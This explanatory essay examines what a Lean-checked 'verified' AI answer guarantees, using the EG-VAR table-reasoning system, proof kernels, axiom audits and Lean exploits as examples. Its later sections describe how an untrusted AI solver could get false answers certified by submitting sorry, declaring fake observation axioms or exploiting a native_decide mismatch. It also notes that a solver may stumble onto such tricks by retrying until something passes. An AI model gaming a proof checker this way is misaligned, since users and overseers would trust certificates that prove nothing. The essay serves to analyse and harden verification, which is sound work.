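# What a Verified AI Analysis Guarantees: Its Trusted Computing Base and the Failures Outside It

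## Trusted and untrusted parts of a verified analysis

A verified AI analysis is an answer that an AI system delivers with a formal proof that a separate program has checked and accepted. A language model usually reads the question, fetches data, settles on an answer and writes an argument for it. Language models make mistakes at each of these steps, often without any sign of doubt, so only a small proof checker can declare the answer verified. Mathematicians already use language models this way, and researchers have begun to try the same approach on factual questions about tables and records, where the answer depends on data as well as logic.

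Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, describes one such system, EG-VAR, which certifies answers about tables. To test whether it relies on its source, Ren took a table of national populations and replaced Egypt's figure, about 85 million, with 12. Yemen's figure stayed at 25,252,000. The question was which country had the larger population. The system looked up both cells, the model wrote a proof that the answer was Yemen, and the checker accepted it, so the system certified "yemen".

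Egypt in fact had more than three times as many people as Yemen, but no part of the system malfunctioned. The tool returned what the cell contained, and 12 is smaller than 25,252,000. Ren counts the run as a success because the test measured faithfulness to the table. Ren also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same question and lookup tools, but no proof checker. The model received the same two numbers and answered "Egypt" three times out of three, even when the prompt began with "According to the table below". That answer was correct, but the retrieved numbers didn't support it. The same habit could produce a wrong answer when the table is right and the model's memory is out of date.

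The certificate is useful, but to judge how useful, a user needs to know which parts of the system must work for it to hold and which failures it does not cover.

### The trusted computing base

In computer security, the trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of components whose failure can break a guarantee. The rest of the system can behave incorrectly, by accident or by design, without breaking it.

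The idea grew out of a problem at the US Air Force. By the early 1970s, people with and without clearance to see secrets could use the same computer at once, and only the operating system kept their data apart. Anderson (1972) concluded in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that the operating systems of the day could not do this if a user set out to break them. These systems had 100,000 instructions or more, and much of that code had unrestricted access to memory. A flaw almost anywhere could therefore expose everything, and nobody had a practical way to validate so much code. Even a carefully written application could not protect the data if somebody had planted a trap door in the operating system.

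Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data or another program against a list of what its user may access. Anderson credits the underlying concept to earlier work by Lampson, Graham and Denning, among others. The monitor must be tamper-proof, it must check every access, including those of the operating system itself, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test until they are satisfied that it is correct. If it meets these conditions, even a buggy or hostile program can only misuse access that its user already had. The inspectors can then concentrate on one small piece of code.

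The US Department of Defense (1985) turned this into a standard for buying and evaluating computers, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, commonly known as the Orange Book. A first version came out in August 1983 (National Computer Security Center, *The Rainbow Books*). The standard calls the security-relevant portions of a system the "trusted computing base". Its preface describes the benefit, which is that most components of the strongest products "can be completely untrusted".

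In this field, calling a part "trusted" means only that the guarantee depends on it, whether or not anyone has good grounds to believe that it works. Calling it trustworthy is a separate claim, which needs evidence. In EG-VAR, the language model that writes the proofs is untrusted, however often it is right, because the checker catches its bad proofs. The lifts, which are the rules that turn a table's contents into claims about the world, are trusted because the checker takes them as given. But a language model drafted the lifts too, and a second one reviewed them. A part's being trusted therefore implies nothing about its quality, only that an undetected mistake in it would do damage.

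### Proof assistants and their kernels

A proof assistant is a program in which people write mathematical statements and proofs in a language precise enough for a computer to check. EG-VAR uses the proof assistant Lean, which is also an ordinary programming language. The MIT lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) give an example small enough to follow by hand. The message is a single bit, true or false, and so is the key. Encryption compares the two and returns false if they are the same and true if they differ. The *statement* is that encrypting twice with the same key gives back the original message.

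The *proof* splits this into the four possible combinations of message and key and computes each. If the message is true and the key false, they differ, so the encrypted bit is true. Encrypting that bit with the same key compares true with false again and gives true, which was the message. The other three combinations also return the original message. The *kernel* is the part of Lean that checks that each step of the finished proof follows by the rules of the logic. An *axiom* is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Lean comes with three standard axioms that ordinary mathematics needs, and users can add more. EG-VAR has to add some because logic alone can't establish facts such as the population of Yemen.

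We put the trust in the checker because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes a run of failed divisions, while checking the suggestion 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. Similarly, the search for a proof can run into any number of dead ends, and a true statement may have a proof that no automated method ever finds. The kernel only has to check the steps of a finished proof, and the result doesn't depend on whether a professor, a search program or a language model wrote it.

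In the propose-and-check pattern, a simple checker verifies the output of a complex and unreliable proposer. Lean's reference kernel is about 8,000 lines of C++, according to Freer and Subramanian. In February 2026, a project formalising the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions merged a single AI-generated contribution of more than 50,000 lines. A reader who trusts the kernel can believe that the theorems follow without reading the proofs in that contribution, but still needs to read the definitions and theorem statements, for reasons given below.

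The small kernel predates language models by half a century. In 1967 the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began work on Automath, in which users wrote out proofs in full so that a fairly simple program could check them. Henk Barendregt later gave the name "de Bruijn criterion" to the requirement that a proof assistant produce proofs that a small independent program can check, ideally one small enough for sceptics to write themselves. Robin Milner's LCF (Logic for Computable Functions), built at Stanford and then at Edinburgh in the 1970s, provided similar protection in a different way. In the Edinburgh version, a theorem is a value of a special data type whose values only the rules of inference can construct. Users may write whatever programs they like on top. A bug in one of those programs can stop it from producing a theorem, but can't make it produce a false one as long as the core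 is correct.

This design reflects Anderson's conditions. The data type ensures that the core is "always invoked", since there is no other way to make a theorem, and the core is small, so there is little to inspect. Lean keeps complete proof objects, following de Bruijn's approach, so independently written checkers such as the Rust program Nanoda can recheck the same proof.

### What the guarantee says

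Every guarantee of this kind is a conditional. If $C_i$ stands for "component $i$ is correct" and $P$ for the property that the system promises, it reads:

$$(C_1 \land C_2 \land \dots \land C_n) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{for every output } a:\ \text{if the system accepts } a, \text{ then } P(a)$$

The components on the left side of the formula are the trusted computing base. The right side covers only outputs that the system accepts. A system that rejected everything would satisfy the formula but be useless, so the guarantee needs to be accompanied by the system's abstention rate.

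$P$ is usually more modest than the word "verified" suggests. For EG-VAR, Ren proves that every observation in an accepted answer's proof traces back to a tool call that took place, and that every inference step passes the kernel under the declared axioms. Both results assume that there are no errors in the kernel, EG-VAR's fixed library of definitions, the lifts or the runtime, which is the ordinary software that runs the tools and assembles the proof file. $P$ does not include the truth of the answer, and Ren states that "The guarantee is conditional".

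A stronger $P$ needs a longer list of trusted parts on the left. "This conclusion follows from the listed axioms" depends on little besides the kernel, the hardware, and the compiler that built the kernel. "This conclusion follows from what the tools really returned" also depends on the tools and the runtime. "This is what the table shows, properly read" adds the lifts. "This is the true answer to the question" further requires correct data and a formal statement that means what the question meant. Two people who disagree over whether an answer is verified may have different properties in mind, so asking which property each one means saves time.

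The Egypt case shows what happens when something on the left is false. In two lines:

> Premise: Egypt has 12 inhabitants and Yemen has 25,252,000.
>
> Theorem: if the premise holds, Yemen has more inhabitants than Egypt.

The theorem remains true whatever anyone learns about Egypt. But its premise is false, so it gives no reason to believe the answer about the two actual countries. An answer based on a false premise can still be right by luck. If the altered cell had read 80 million, the premise would still have been false, but the answer "Egypt" would have been right.

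In a proof assistant, it is easy to overlook that a proof establishes its conclusion only if the axioms are true. Once the population figures are entered as axioms, the displayed theorem is just that Yemen has more inhabitants than Egypt. A reader has to use Lean to list the axioms the theorem depends on.

Further rigour often helps least in the component that is already the most rigorous. Let $q_i$ be the chance that component $i$ fails on a given question. An accepted answer can lack $P$ only if at least one component has failed, so the chance that the system accepts such an answer is at most $q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_n$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the kernel fails once in a million questions and the lifts once in a hundred. The bound is then slightly over one in a hundred, and a perfect kernel would lower it by only one in a million.

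Cedar, an authorization language from Amazon Web Services, is an industrial example in which one of the conditions is outside the proof. As Freer and Subramanian describe it, the company's engineers wrote a model of Cedar in 1,700 lines of Lean and proved properties of that model in another 5,700. The production system is a separate program of 15,700 lines of Rust, so the proofs protect users only if that program behaves like the Lean model. The engineers support this assumption by running 100 million tests a night that compare the two. The Lean work found four bugs that testing had missed, but the evidence that the Rust program matches the model still comes from tests, so an honest statement of the guarantee has to list that match among the $C_i$.

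### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking whether a product meets its stated requirements, from validation, which is checking whether those requirements are the right ones. A kernel does only verification. It checks a proof against a formal statement, but it cannot check whether the statement expresses what its author meant.

Freer and Subramanian call the gap specification risk, and their best example comes from school calculus. The derivative of $x^p$ is $p\,x^{p-1}$, but not everywhere. The square root, where $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, has no derivative at zero because the curve is vertical there. Lean's mathematical library nonetheless states this rule without exceptions, and the kernel accepts it, because the library sets the derivative to 0 wherever a function has none. By a similar convention, the right-hand side is also 0 at that point, so the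 equation holds. A reader who took the theorem at face value would conclude that the square root curve is flat at zero, where it is actually vertical. The library also has a second version of the rule that states the condition ($x \neq 0$ or $p \geq 1$). Both theorems are correct, and only someone who knows the original question can tell which one answers it.

People who built secure computers ran into the same limit. Anderson insisted that a reference monitor was no substitute for a model of what "secure" should mean, and that different uses and threats would call for different models. The Department of Defense warned buyers that passing its formal evaluation did not mean a product was approved for use in any particular setting. A separate authority had to decide that based on the actual job. Ren similarly distinguishes EG-VAR's formal safety, meaning that the kernel accepted the proof against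 the committed rules, from its semantic faithfulness, meaning that the formal statement matches the question. The theorems cover formal safety, but Ren has to measure semantic faithfulness by comparing answers with a set of reference answers.

Even the Egypt question has this problem. Because the table was doctored, "Which country has a larger population?" and "Which country has a larger population according to this table?" have different correct answers, and EG-VAR's proof answers only the second.

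### The parts in order

A verified answer about a table passes through these parts:

1. The question, in ordinary language. It is the standard for everything after it, and no program checks it.
2. The formal statement, a translation of the question into Lean. A language model may write it, and the guarantee does not cover whether it matches the question.
3. The source data, here a table. The guarantee does not cover whether the data are true.
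4. The tools that read the table, together with the runtime that calls them and records what they returned. Both are trusted.
5. The lifts, which take a fact about storage ("this cell contains 12") to a claim about the world ("Egypt has 12 inhabitants"). They are trusted, since the kernel accepts them as axioms.
6. The proof, which a language model writes. It is untrusted.
7. The kernel, which accepts or rejects the proof. It is trusted.

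## How one system turns a question into a certified answer

EG-VAR divides the work among four layers. The lowest is a fixed set of ordinary programs that read a table. They can look up a cell, add up a column, count the rows that meet a condition or find the row with the largest value. The second layer is the lifts for that table, and the third is Lean's kernel. The top layer is a language model that Ren calls the solver. It chooses which tools to call, decides on an answer and writes the proof.

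The lifts form a separate layer because EG-VAR uses two vocabularies. One describes storage, with predicates such as `CellAt` (this row has this value in this column) and `MaxCell` (this row has the column's largest value). The other describes the world, with predicates such as `HasProperty`, `SumWhere` and `ArgmaxWhere`, where "argmax" means the thing with the highest score, not the score itself. Only a lift can take a statement from the first vocabulary to the second. Someone has to prepare the lifts for each table, but one lift can be used for many questions. The population table from the Egypt test has 63 lifts, one of which covers "which country has the highest..." for every numeric column.

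Two other model roles come before the solver. An analyst reads the table and writes a guide to it, and a formalizer uses the guide to translate the question into a formal goal. At each step, the solver then either calls a tool, whose result goes into a log, or submits a proof. If the kernel rejects the proof, the solver gets the error message and can try again until it runs out of steps.

### The largest crater

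Ren follows one question through the system: "Which crater has the largest diameter?", asked about a table of lunar craters. In the general form that EG-VAR uses for such questions, the goal is:

```
Σ (e : String) (v : Value),
  Evidence Grade.Verified (ArgmaxWhere "diameter (km)" Cond.all e v)
```

The Σ denotes a dependent sum, a type whose members are packages of several items. Here, each package contains a string `e`, a value `v`, and Verified evidence that `e` is the crater with the largest diameter and that this diameter is `v`. `Cond.all` means that the question covers every row. The sum is "dependent" because the type of the evidence depends on the first two items, so evidence about Cleopatra fits only into a package in which `e` is "cleopatra". To prove the goal, the solver must construct one such package.

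It first requests the operation `argmax_with_id` on the column "diameter (km)", with "name" as the column that identifies the rows. The runtime searches the column and gets the row "cleopatra" and the value 78, which it stores as the exact fraction 78/1 to avoid rounding in later arithmetic. It then packages this result with a record of the query and the table to form the attested payload.

An interpretation function, written in Lean, turns the payload into two storage facts about a row *r*. The largest value in the diameter column is 78 and stands in row *r*, and the "name" cell of row *r* contains "cleopatra". The lift for this table then combines them:

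$$\frac{\text{Verified: MaxCell}(col, c, r, v) \qquad \text{Verified: CellAt}(r, \text{“name”}, n)}{\text{Verified: ArgmaxWhere}(col, c, n, v)}$$

In words, if row *r* has the largest value *v* in some column among the rows that meet condition *c*, and *r* has the name *n*, then *n* is the thing with the largest value. This rule relies on a judgment about the table, that the "name" column identifies the crater each row describes. If that column held the names of the astronomers who discovered the craters, the same rule would certify an astronomer's name as the answer instead of the name of the 78 km wide crater.

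The solver's proof fills in "cleopatra" for `e` and 78 for `v`, and supplies the lift, applied to the two storage facts, as the evidence. The kernel checks that the evidence matches those values. EG-VAR then publishes the first item in the accepted package, "cleopatra". If the solver had filled in "tycho" for `e`, the goal would have required evidence about Tycho, but the lift would still have produced evidence about Cleopatra, and the kernel would have rejected the mismatch. The same mechanism kept the model from certifying "Egypt" when the doctored table pointed to Yemen.

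For a question like this one, though, the kernel only ensures that the published answer is the one the tool returned. It doesn't find the largest crater or check that the search program found it. `ArgmaxWhere` is a bare symbol with no definition in EG-VAR's library, and the kernel never receives the column of diameters. If a bug made the search program skip the last row, the kernel would still accept the proof.

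The proof must establish more when a question takes several steps. Another of Ren's examples asks how many more people the Spanish Inquisition's tribunal in Córdoba executed than the one in Valencia, counting executions in person and in effigy. That takes four sums from the table, and the proof must also establish that 34 = (17 + 19) − (2 + 0), using `native_decide`, a Lean command that runs compiled code. Such questions are a minority in Ren's main benchmark, where 105 of the 120 questions rest on a single tool result.

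### Verified evidence and the lower grades

The rule that is meant to control the word "Verified" is called `mkVerified`. With its variables renamed and their type declarations left out, Ren's Lean code for it comes to this:

```
axiom mkVerified
  (returned : Attested_T tool query payload)
  (derived : ClaimOf claim (interp_T tool query payload)) :
  Evidence Grade.Verified claim
```

The two middle lines are the conditions. The first, `returned`, is a witness that the tool returned this payload for this query. The second, `derived`, is a proof that the interpretation function derives the claim from the payload. Anyone who supplies both gets Verified evidence for the claim.

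The first condition provides the protection because no rule of logic produces such a witness. Only the runtime adds one to the proof file, and only after a tool call, so a solver that never called the tool has no witness to supply.

Verified is the highest of four grades, followed by Supported, Plausible and Speculative. A second axiom, `downcast`, turns evidence of one grade into evidence of the same or a lower grade, and EG-VAR's library has no rule for raising a grade. A conclusion therefore can't have a higher grade than its weakest premise. For example, common sense contributed by a model is graded Plausible at best, so nothing built on it can be Verified. Ren also intends the lower grades for stale sources and for sources that contradict each other, but leaves testing conflicting sources to future work.

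EG-VAR also keeps claims about the world separate from Lean's ordinary propositions by giving them their own type, `WProp`. In ordinary logic a contradiction proves everything, so if a table gave Egypt two different populations and both were added as plain axioms, a solver might be able to prove any answer. With `WProp`, evidence for a world claim does not make it a theorem of Lean, so conflicting evidence can coexist without creating a contradiction in Lean's logic. Ren treats this separation as an implementation detail and doesn't offer it as a theorem.

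### The threat model

In Ren's threat model, the trusted parts are the kernel, EG-VAR's own Lean library (the "prelude", about 1,000 lines in active use), the audited lifts for the table, and the Python runtime, including the tools. The language models are untrusted in their three roles as analyst, formalizer and solver. They may hallucinate, but they can't add axioms.

The threat model puts three kinds of failure out of scope:

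1. The formal goal does not mean what the question meant.
2. An audited lift is wrong about what the table's contents mean.
3. Somebody or something has corrupted the source data in a way that gets past the runtime's "identity-cell validator". The name suggests a check on the cells that say what each row is about.

The lifts are thus both trusted and excluded, which is consistent because the theorems take the lifts as given and so can't protect against a bad one.

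The first exclusion also applies to systems that use no outside data. *Magenta* (2026) describes one that solves mathematics problems informally and then proves the solutions in Lean. A learned judge, not the kernel, decides whether the formal statement matches the problem, so the paper calls the result a "soft" certificate. A companion paper, *EG-VAR*, starts from the same failure, in which every tool call succeeds but the system checks the answer against the wrong claim. It sorts verified-but-wrong answers into attestation gaps, deduction gaps and formalizer mistakes. Wrong lifts have no category of their own, although the threat model treats them separately.

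### Two theorems and their proof

The theorems concern the axioms that a finished proof depends on. Lean can list these with the command `#print axioms`, and a script called `verify_axioms.py` compares the list with what Ren permits. There are four permitted groups:

- B1, the axioms of EG-VAR's own library, such as `mkVerified` and `downcast`.
- B2, the three standard axioms of Lean.
- B3, observations, which the runtime writes into the proof file to record tool results. Two axioms that merely name the tools also belong here.
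- B4, the lifts for the table in question. Their names must begin with `lift_` and a code that identifies the table.

A proof file complies if every axiom in the list belongs to one of these groups, the proof contains no `sorry` (Lean's placeholder for a missing step), and it uses either `mkVerified` or at least one observation and one lift.

Let $D$ be the set of axioms that the proof depends on. Theorem 3.1 applies to a run that ended in Verified and produced a compliant file. It can be written as:

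$$D \subseteq B_1 \cup B_2 \cup B_3 \cup B_4 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{every observation in } D \cap B_3 \text{ has an earlier tool call in the log}$$

The theorem also establishes that all remaining axioms come from the other three groups. By Theorem 3.2, every inference step the system accepts as part of a Verified answer type-checks in Lean's kernel under the declared axioms.

Ren argues for both theorems in prose, using three lemmas. The first is that if the kernel check succeeds, the proof proves the goal, given the axioms declared in the file and its imports. The second is that the runtime writes an observation into the file only after a tool call has succeeded and its result has been logged. The third is that a lift's name follows a fixed pattern that no observation or library axiom shares, so the script can't misclassify any of them. Together, the lemmas imply that the kernel accepted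 the proof, the proof uses only permitted axioms, and each observation among those axioms traces back to a logged call (Theorem 3.1). Theorem 3.2 follows from the first lemma alone, almost by definition, since a step counts as accepted only if the kernel has type-checked it.

### Testing the argument

Theorem 3.1 assumes that the proof file complies, so its claim about "all remaining axioms" only repeats that assumption. The theorem's new content is its claim about observations. Both claims depend on compliance, so it is important to know who checks for it and when.

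Ren gives two accounts of when an answer is marked Verified. In the main text, the pipeline marks it as soon as the kernel accepts the file. The pipeline does not call the audit script, which is there for anyone who wants to recheck the file afterwards. In Appendix P, a separate program, the orchestrator, runs both the kernel check and the audit, and publishes an answer as Verified only if both succeed. The two accounts are compatible if the pipeline applies the label provisionally and the orchestrator confirms it. But anyone who ran the pipeline alone would then get answers marked Verified without any test of the theorem's assumption. This doesn't affect the benchmark results, since Ren reports that all 120 proofs passed the audit.

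To see why the order matters, suppose the formalizer mistakenly wrote a goal that required only a string. The solver could prove it with any string, without calling a tool, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof. Only the audit would catch the mistake, because the proof would contain neither `mkVerified` nor an observation.

A slightly different mistake would also pass the audit. Suppose the goal requires a string and, separately, evidence about whichever crater is largest, but does not require the two to match. The solver could call the tool, prove the part about Cleopatra, and write "tycho" in the answer slot. That proof would comply because it depends on a genuine tool result and a genuine lift. Ren's claim that no Verified output can appear without an attested tool result "under any formalizer" would still hold, but the answer would be made up. The theorem ensures only that evidence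 is present, so the goal must ensure that the evidence supports the answer. A goal that doesn't falls under the first exclusion.

The lemma about observations has a different weakness, because it is a claim about a Python program that Ren establishes by reading the code. One function of 315 lines builds the proof file. Ren lists nine places in it that write axioms, and all but the one that names the tools run only when the log already has a matching entry. A text search for phrases such as "axiom obs" turned up no others that write to the file. This is a reasonable way to check a program of that size, but it is only as reliable as any other code review, and it applies only to the version Ren read. The text search would also miss any line that the program assembles from smaller pieces.

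The program doesn't write the whole file, because the runtime inserts the solver's proof into it. If a solver could close its proof early and declare its own axiom, with a name like those of the observations, the audit would classify it by name as a genuine observation. Ren says that the runtime prevents this by confining the models to dictionary entries, a goal type and a proof body. The guarantee depends on this confinement, but the proof of the lemma doesn't cover how it works.

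Verified evidence can come from declared source lifts as well as from `mkVerified`, although the main text says of `mkVerified` that "There is no other path". In the abstract on the conference website, Ren likewise says that the kernel awards the label "via tool-attestation axioms", but the abstract of the full paper correctly adds "and declared source lifts". Each lift is an axiom whose conclusion is Verified evidence, as the crater rule shows. Lean would accept a lift with no premises, or one that turned Plausible evidence into Verified, as readily as it accepts the sensible ones. So the ban on raising grades also holds only as long as nobody writes a lift that breaks it.

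The appendix also allows a file to comply without `mkVerified`, provided it has an observation and a lift. Crater questions seem to take that route. For an argmax question, the runtime's current code writes three axioms: a row, a fact about the maximum and a fact about a cell. The crater lift accepts only Verified evidence as input, so the last two must already be Verified when the runtime writes them. The program appears to follow a less tidy path than the walk-through of the crater question, which includes an attestation witness and an interpretation function.

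The kernel has to trust the runtime on either route, because the attestation witness that `mkVerified` requires is also an axiom that the runtime writes. With `mkVerified`, a Lean function determines which claims follow from the payload, and the kernel checks the result. On the direct route, Python does this step, and an error there would enter the proof as Verified evidence without that check. Theorem 3.1 still holds, because it does not mention `mkVerified`. It is more accurate to say that Verified evidence can come from `mkVerified`, the runtime's observations or the lifts, and that the solver cannot write any of these.

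### The first benchmark

Ren tested EG-VAR on questions from TableBench, a public collection of questions about tables. The first test, Tier 1, has 120 questions, each about a different table. Most ask for a count, a mean, a sum or the top item. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered them under four conditions. It got 107 right with only the table, 113 with the full set of tools, and 114 with the tools restricted to a menu suited to each table. It got all 120 right in EG-VAR, which adds a formal goal, the lifts and the kernel to that same menu.

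The tools account for about half of the improvement over the bare table, and the comparison between 114 and 120 is supposed to show what the rest of EG-VAR adds. These are the six questions that made the difference:

| Question (shortened) | Reference answer, matched by EG-VAR | Same model and tools, no kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Which time has the lowest local magnitude? | 27 November 1954 | 08:36 |
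| Total population of regions with a Manchu share above a threshold | 3,123,625,869 | 153,259,452 |
| How many individuals have a "Number" above 1500? | 14 | 40 |
| How many parties have more than 10% of the votes? | 3 | 4 |
| Difference in goals between the top forward and the top midfielder | 7 | 6 |
| Average US viewers for Season 1, in millions | 8.45 | 6.29 |

"Which time" in the first question could mean a date or a time of day. The prepared goal settled on the date, so EG-VAR couldn't answer with a time of day, whereas the model on its own had to guess. Ren says as much in Appendix F, where the credit goes to the goal and the kernel together, "not proof checking alone". (Ren describes the 120 questions as unambiguous, which this one plainly isn't.)

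The question about goals looks similar. The table has separate columns for league goals and total goals, and the correct answer uses the total. When Sonnet later had to write its own formal goal for this question, it picked league goals, and EG-VAR certified the answer 6. The model had given the same wrong answer with tools alone, so reading the wrong column both times is a likelier explanation than the incomplete arithmetic Ren cites. In Tier 1, the prepared formal goal had already specified the total-goals column.

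The reference answer to the population question, 3.1 billion people, is impossible because it is more than twice the population of China, where nearly all Manchus live. Perhaps the table has rows for totals and the sum counts them along with the regions. EG-VAR got a point for certifying it because it matched the reference, while the model without the kernel lost a point for giving a number that is at least possible.

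Six questions are a small sample. If the two set-ups were equally good, all six disagreements would fall on the same side about 3% of the time, or about 6% of the time for the five left after excluding the population question. The larger problem is that EG-VAR differs from its nearest competitor in several ways at once. None of the four conditions gives the model the formal goal and the tools without the kernel. Such a run would show how much of the gain comes from proof checking and how much from telling the model precisely what the question means. Judging by the six cases, I expect the goal to account for a good part of the gain.

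Because the goals were prepared in advance, Tier 1 can't measure mis-formalization. Ren acknowledges this, describing the match between question and goal as holding "by construction". Language models did most of the construction. Claude Sonnet drafted each goal from the question and the raw table, GPT-5.4 reviewed the draft, and Lean checked that it was well formed. Ren looked at acceptance rates and recurring faults but didn't edit individual goals.

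A model's review may not settle the matter. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) tested whether language models could find known errors in Lean versions of mathematics problems. The models caught most of the errors but also raised many false alarms. They did well when the discrepancy was explicit, such as a mismatched definition, and much worse when they had to judge whether the Lean statement preserved the problem's intent. Goals about tables are simpler than most mathematics, so the result may not fully apply to them. When Sonnet wrote the goals during the run, Ren classed 3.3% of the outcomes as formalizer errors.

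### Abstention

If the solver runs out of steps without an accepted proof, EG-VAR abstains rather than falling back on the model's best guess. The table may have no suitable lift, or the solver may have failed to find a proof that exists. An abstention does not mean that the claim is false, because the system has a separate outcome for that, a proof of the refutation.

Ren illustrates this with a Tier 1 question that required ranking the rows by one column and summing another. The table had no lift for that operation on the relevant column, so the kernel rejected every attempt and EG-VAR abstained. The same model with tools but no kernel ran a related operation and gave an answer that happened to be right. Ren accepts losing the point to avoid guessing. But a lost point is inconsistent with the score of 120 out of 120, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The example may date from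 an earlier version of the question set.

Taken at face value, the Tier 1 score means an abstention rate of zero, but only on questions where someone had already prepared a provable goal and the lifts to prove it. When the models wrote their own goals, EG-VAR gave no certified answer to 8 of the 120 questions with Sonnet and 6 with Claude Opus.

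## The proof checker and the audit of axioms

EG-VAR's solver submits its proof as text, which Lean has to convert into a form its kernel can check. After the kernel accepts the proof, someone still has to find out which axioms it used.

### From proof text to accepted theorem

Here is a complete Lean theorem:

```
theorem small : 2 + 2 = 4 := by decide
```

The part before `:=` is the statement, and the part after it specifies how to find a proof. Lean first *parses* the line, splitting it into symbols and arranging them in a tree. The next stage, *elaboration*, fills in what the author left out. Lean infers that the numerals are natural numbers and that `+` is addition of natural numbers. It also runs `decide`, a tactic (a program that constructs a proof). `decide` finds a procedure for testing whether two natural numbers are equal, runs it, and turns the answer "yes" into a proof. Elaboration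 produces a fully explicit statement and proof, often much longer than the original text.

The kernel receives only these two items. It works out what the proof proves and compares that with the statement, so if a bug in a tactic produces a wrong proof, the comparison should fail. The comparison can't catch errors in the statement itself. The kernel has only the elaborated version, so misleading notation can lead to a genuine proof of the wrong thing.

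When Lean's kernel accepts a theorem, the editor shows two blue check marks beside it. According to the Lean reference manual, the marks mean that the theorem follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. But they appear regardless of what those axioms are.

### The sorry placeholder

People rarely write a long proof from start to finish. They may prove the main theorem from a lemma and postpone the lemma, writing `sorry` where its proof should go. This works for any statement:

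```
theorem wrong : 2 + 2 = 5 := by sorry
```

Lean gives a warning, but the kernel accepts the theorem. During elaboration, Lean replaces `sorry` with a use of the axiom `sorryAx`, which supplies a proof of anything, so the theorem does follow from that axiom. The kernel cannot distinguish bad axioms from good ones. An axiom must be a well-formed statement, and according to the *Axioms* chapter of Lean's manual, there are "no further requirements".

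Koomullil (2026), in *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory*, guards against this with a two-part test. In Koomullil's system, a machine-learning layer scores how well a product matches each element of a patent claim, and Lean certifies calculations based on the scores. An untrusted program writes the certificates. If it answered every proof obligation with `sorry`, a kernel check alone would accept them all. Koomullil therefore also runs `#print axioms` and accepts a certificate only if the list contains nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms:

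- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: it is possible to pick an element from any type that has at least one.
- `Quot.sound`: if a relation links two elements, they become equal when the type is divided up by that relation.

The audit has to follow the whole chain of dependencies. A theorem gets its blue check marks even if it depends on an earlier theorem whose proof is `sorry`, so searching the final file for `sorry` isn't enough.

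Lean reports an explicit `sorry` as a warning, not an error. Unless EG-VAR's pipeline treats that warning as a failure, a solver could get a provisional Verified by submitting `sorry` as its entire proof, and only the later audit would catch it.

The audit is also harder for EG-VAR than for Koomullil. Koomullil's theorems take the patent scores as inputs, so they need no axioms about the world, and the audit compares the axioms they use with three fixed names. In EG-VAR, every question can bring new axioms, so a fixed list is not enough. Ren could have made these axioms premises of the theorem instead, as in "if the tool returned this, and this rule holds, then the answer is Cleopatra". Someone would still have to check the premises, but they would be visible in the theorem's statement, and the list of permitted axioms could be much shorter and mostly fixed.

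### Arithmetic by compiled code

With `decide`, the kernel repeats the computation, which can be slow. The variant `native_decide` compiles the test to machine code, runs it, and adds an axiom stating that the compiled program gave the right answer. The kernel then accepts the answer without repeating the computation.

This adds the compiler and some of Lean's library to the trusted computing base. Certain library functions have two versions, a logical definition for the kernel and a faster replacement for compiled programs. The new axiom is safe only if the two versions always agree.

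*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), posted by the security company Trail of Bits on 9 September, describes a case in which a function's logical definition and compiled version disagreed. Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but Andrew Wiles's proof is very long, and Anthropic's recent formalization has 13 million lines of Lean. Trail of Bits' "proof" fits in a screenshot, and Lean marked it with blue check marks. It relied on a function that cuts a piece out of a string. For one extreme input, the logical definition returned an empty string and the compiled version returned a non-empty one. Together, the two results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any theorem follows from a contradiction.

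The mismatch affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the developers removed it five days after it was reported. The kernel was not at fault, and an axiom audit detects the trick. `#print axioms` listed the three standard axioms for the fake proof, plus a fourth with `native_decide` in its name.

One of EG-VAR's own examples has the same problem. The proof about the Inquisition's tribunals establishes its final answer, 34, with `native_decide`, and this should add an axiom to the list. That axiom fits none of Ren's four permitted groups, so the audit should reject the proof.

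Ren's theorem uses the looser phrase "standard Lean 4 core axioms". One could stretch that phrase to cover `Lean.trustCompiler`, which comes with Lean and which an earlier edition of the manual gives as the sign of native evaluation. In the version that Trail of Bits used, though, Lean builds the name of the native-evaluation axiom from the theorem's name, so a fixed list couldn't include it. Since all 120 benchmark proofs passed the audit, perhaps none of them uses `native_decide`, or perhaps the script permits more than the paper describes. Running `#print axioms` on the Inquisition proof would help show which explanation is right.

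A compiler is very unlikely to get 34 wrong. The omission still matters because Ren's threat model doesn't include the compiler among the trusted parts, and the solver writes the proof. A solver allowed to use `native_decide` on anything could apply it to a function like the one Trail of Bits found. According to the manual, external checkers also can't recheck such proofs, because they have no access to the compiler. For sums this small, the kernel could probably do the arithmetic, and EG-VAR could forbid `native_decide`.

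### Proofs from an untrusted source

Tactics are programs, and they can do anything a program can do. They normally run in the same process as the kernel, so they share its memory. A hostile tactic can therefore tamper with Lean's records, for example by adding a theorem that the kernel never checked, without having to get a false proof past the kernel.

For this reason, Lean's developers distinguish honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit the system. They put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. A model can produce such an exploit without bad intentions, because a solver like EG-VAR's keeps trying until something passes, whether that is a valid proof or a trick.

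The manual describes two stronger checks for such cases. The first, `lean4checker`, runs the stored proofs through the kernel again. This catches theorems that somebody added without a kernel check. But it assumes that the stored files have a valid structure, so an attacker who can write corrupt files might still evade it.

The second, `comparator`, is for proofs that may come from a determined attacker. The user first writes the theorem statement in a separate "challenge" file, because a proof file can otherwise change what its own theorem means. Comparator builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, which limits the damage hostile code can do, and exports the finished proof as data. Outside the sandbox, it checks the format, replays the proof through the kernel, and compares the proved statement with the challenge.

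On the Lean community's chat forum, Rute (2025) had proposed that a tool like this should trace axioms, compare the theorem with a reference statement, and have no known exploits. Rute would let the tool reject some valid proofs but never accept an invalid one, the same preference that leads EG-VAR to abstain.

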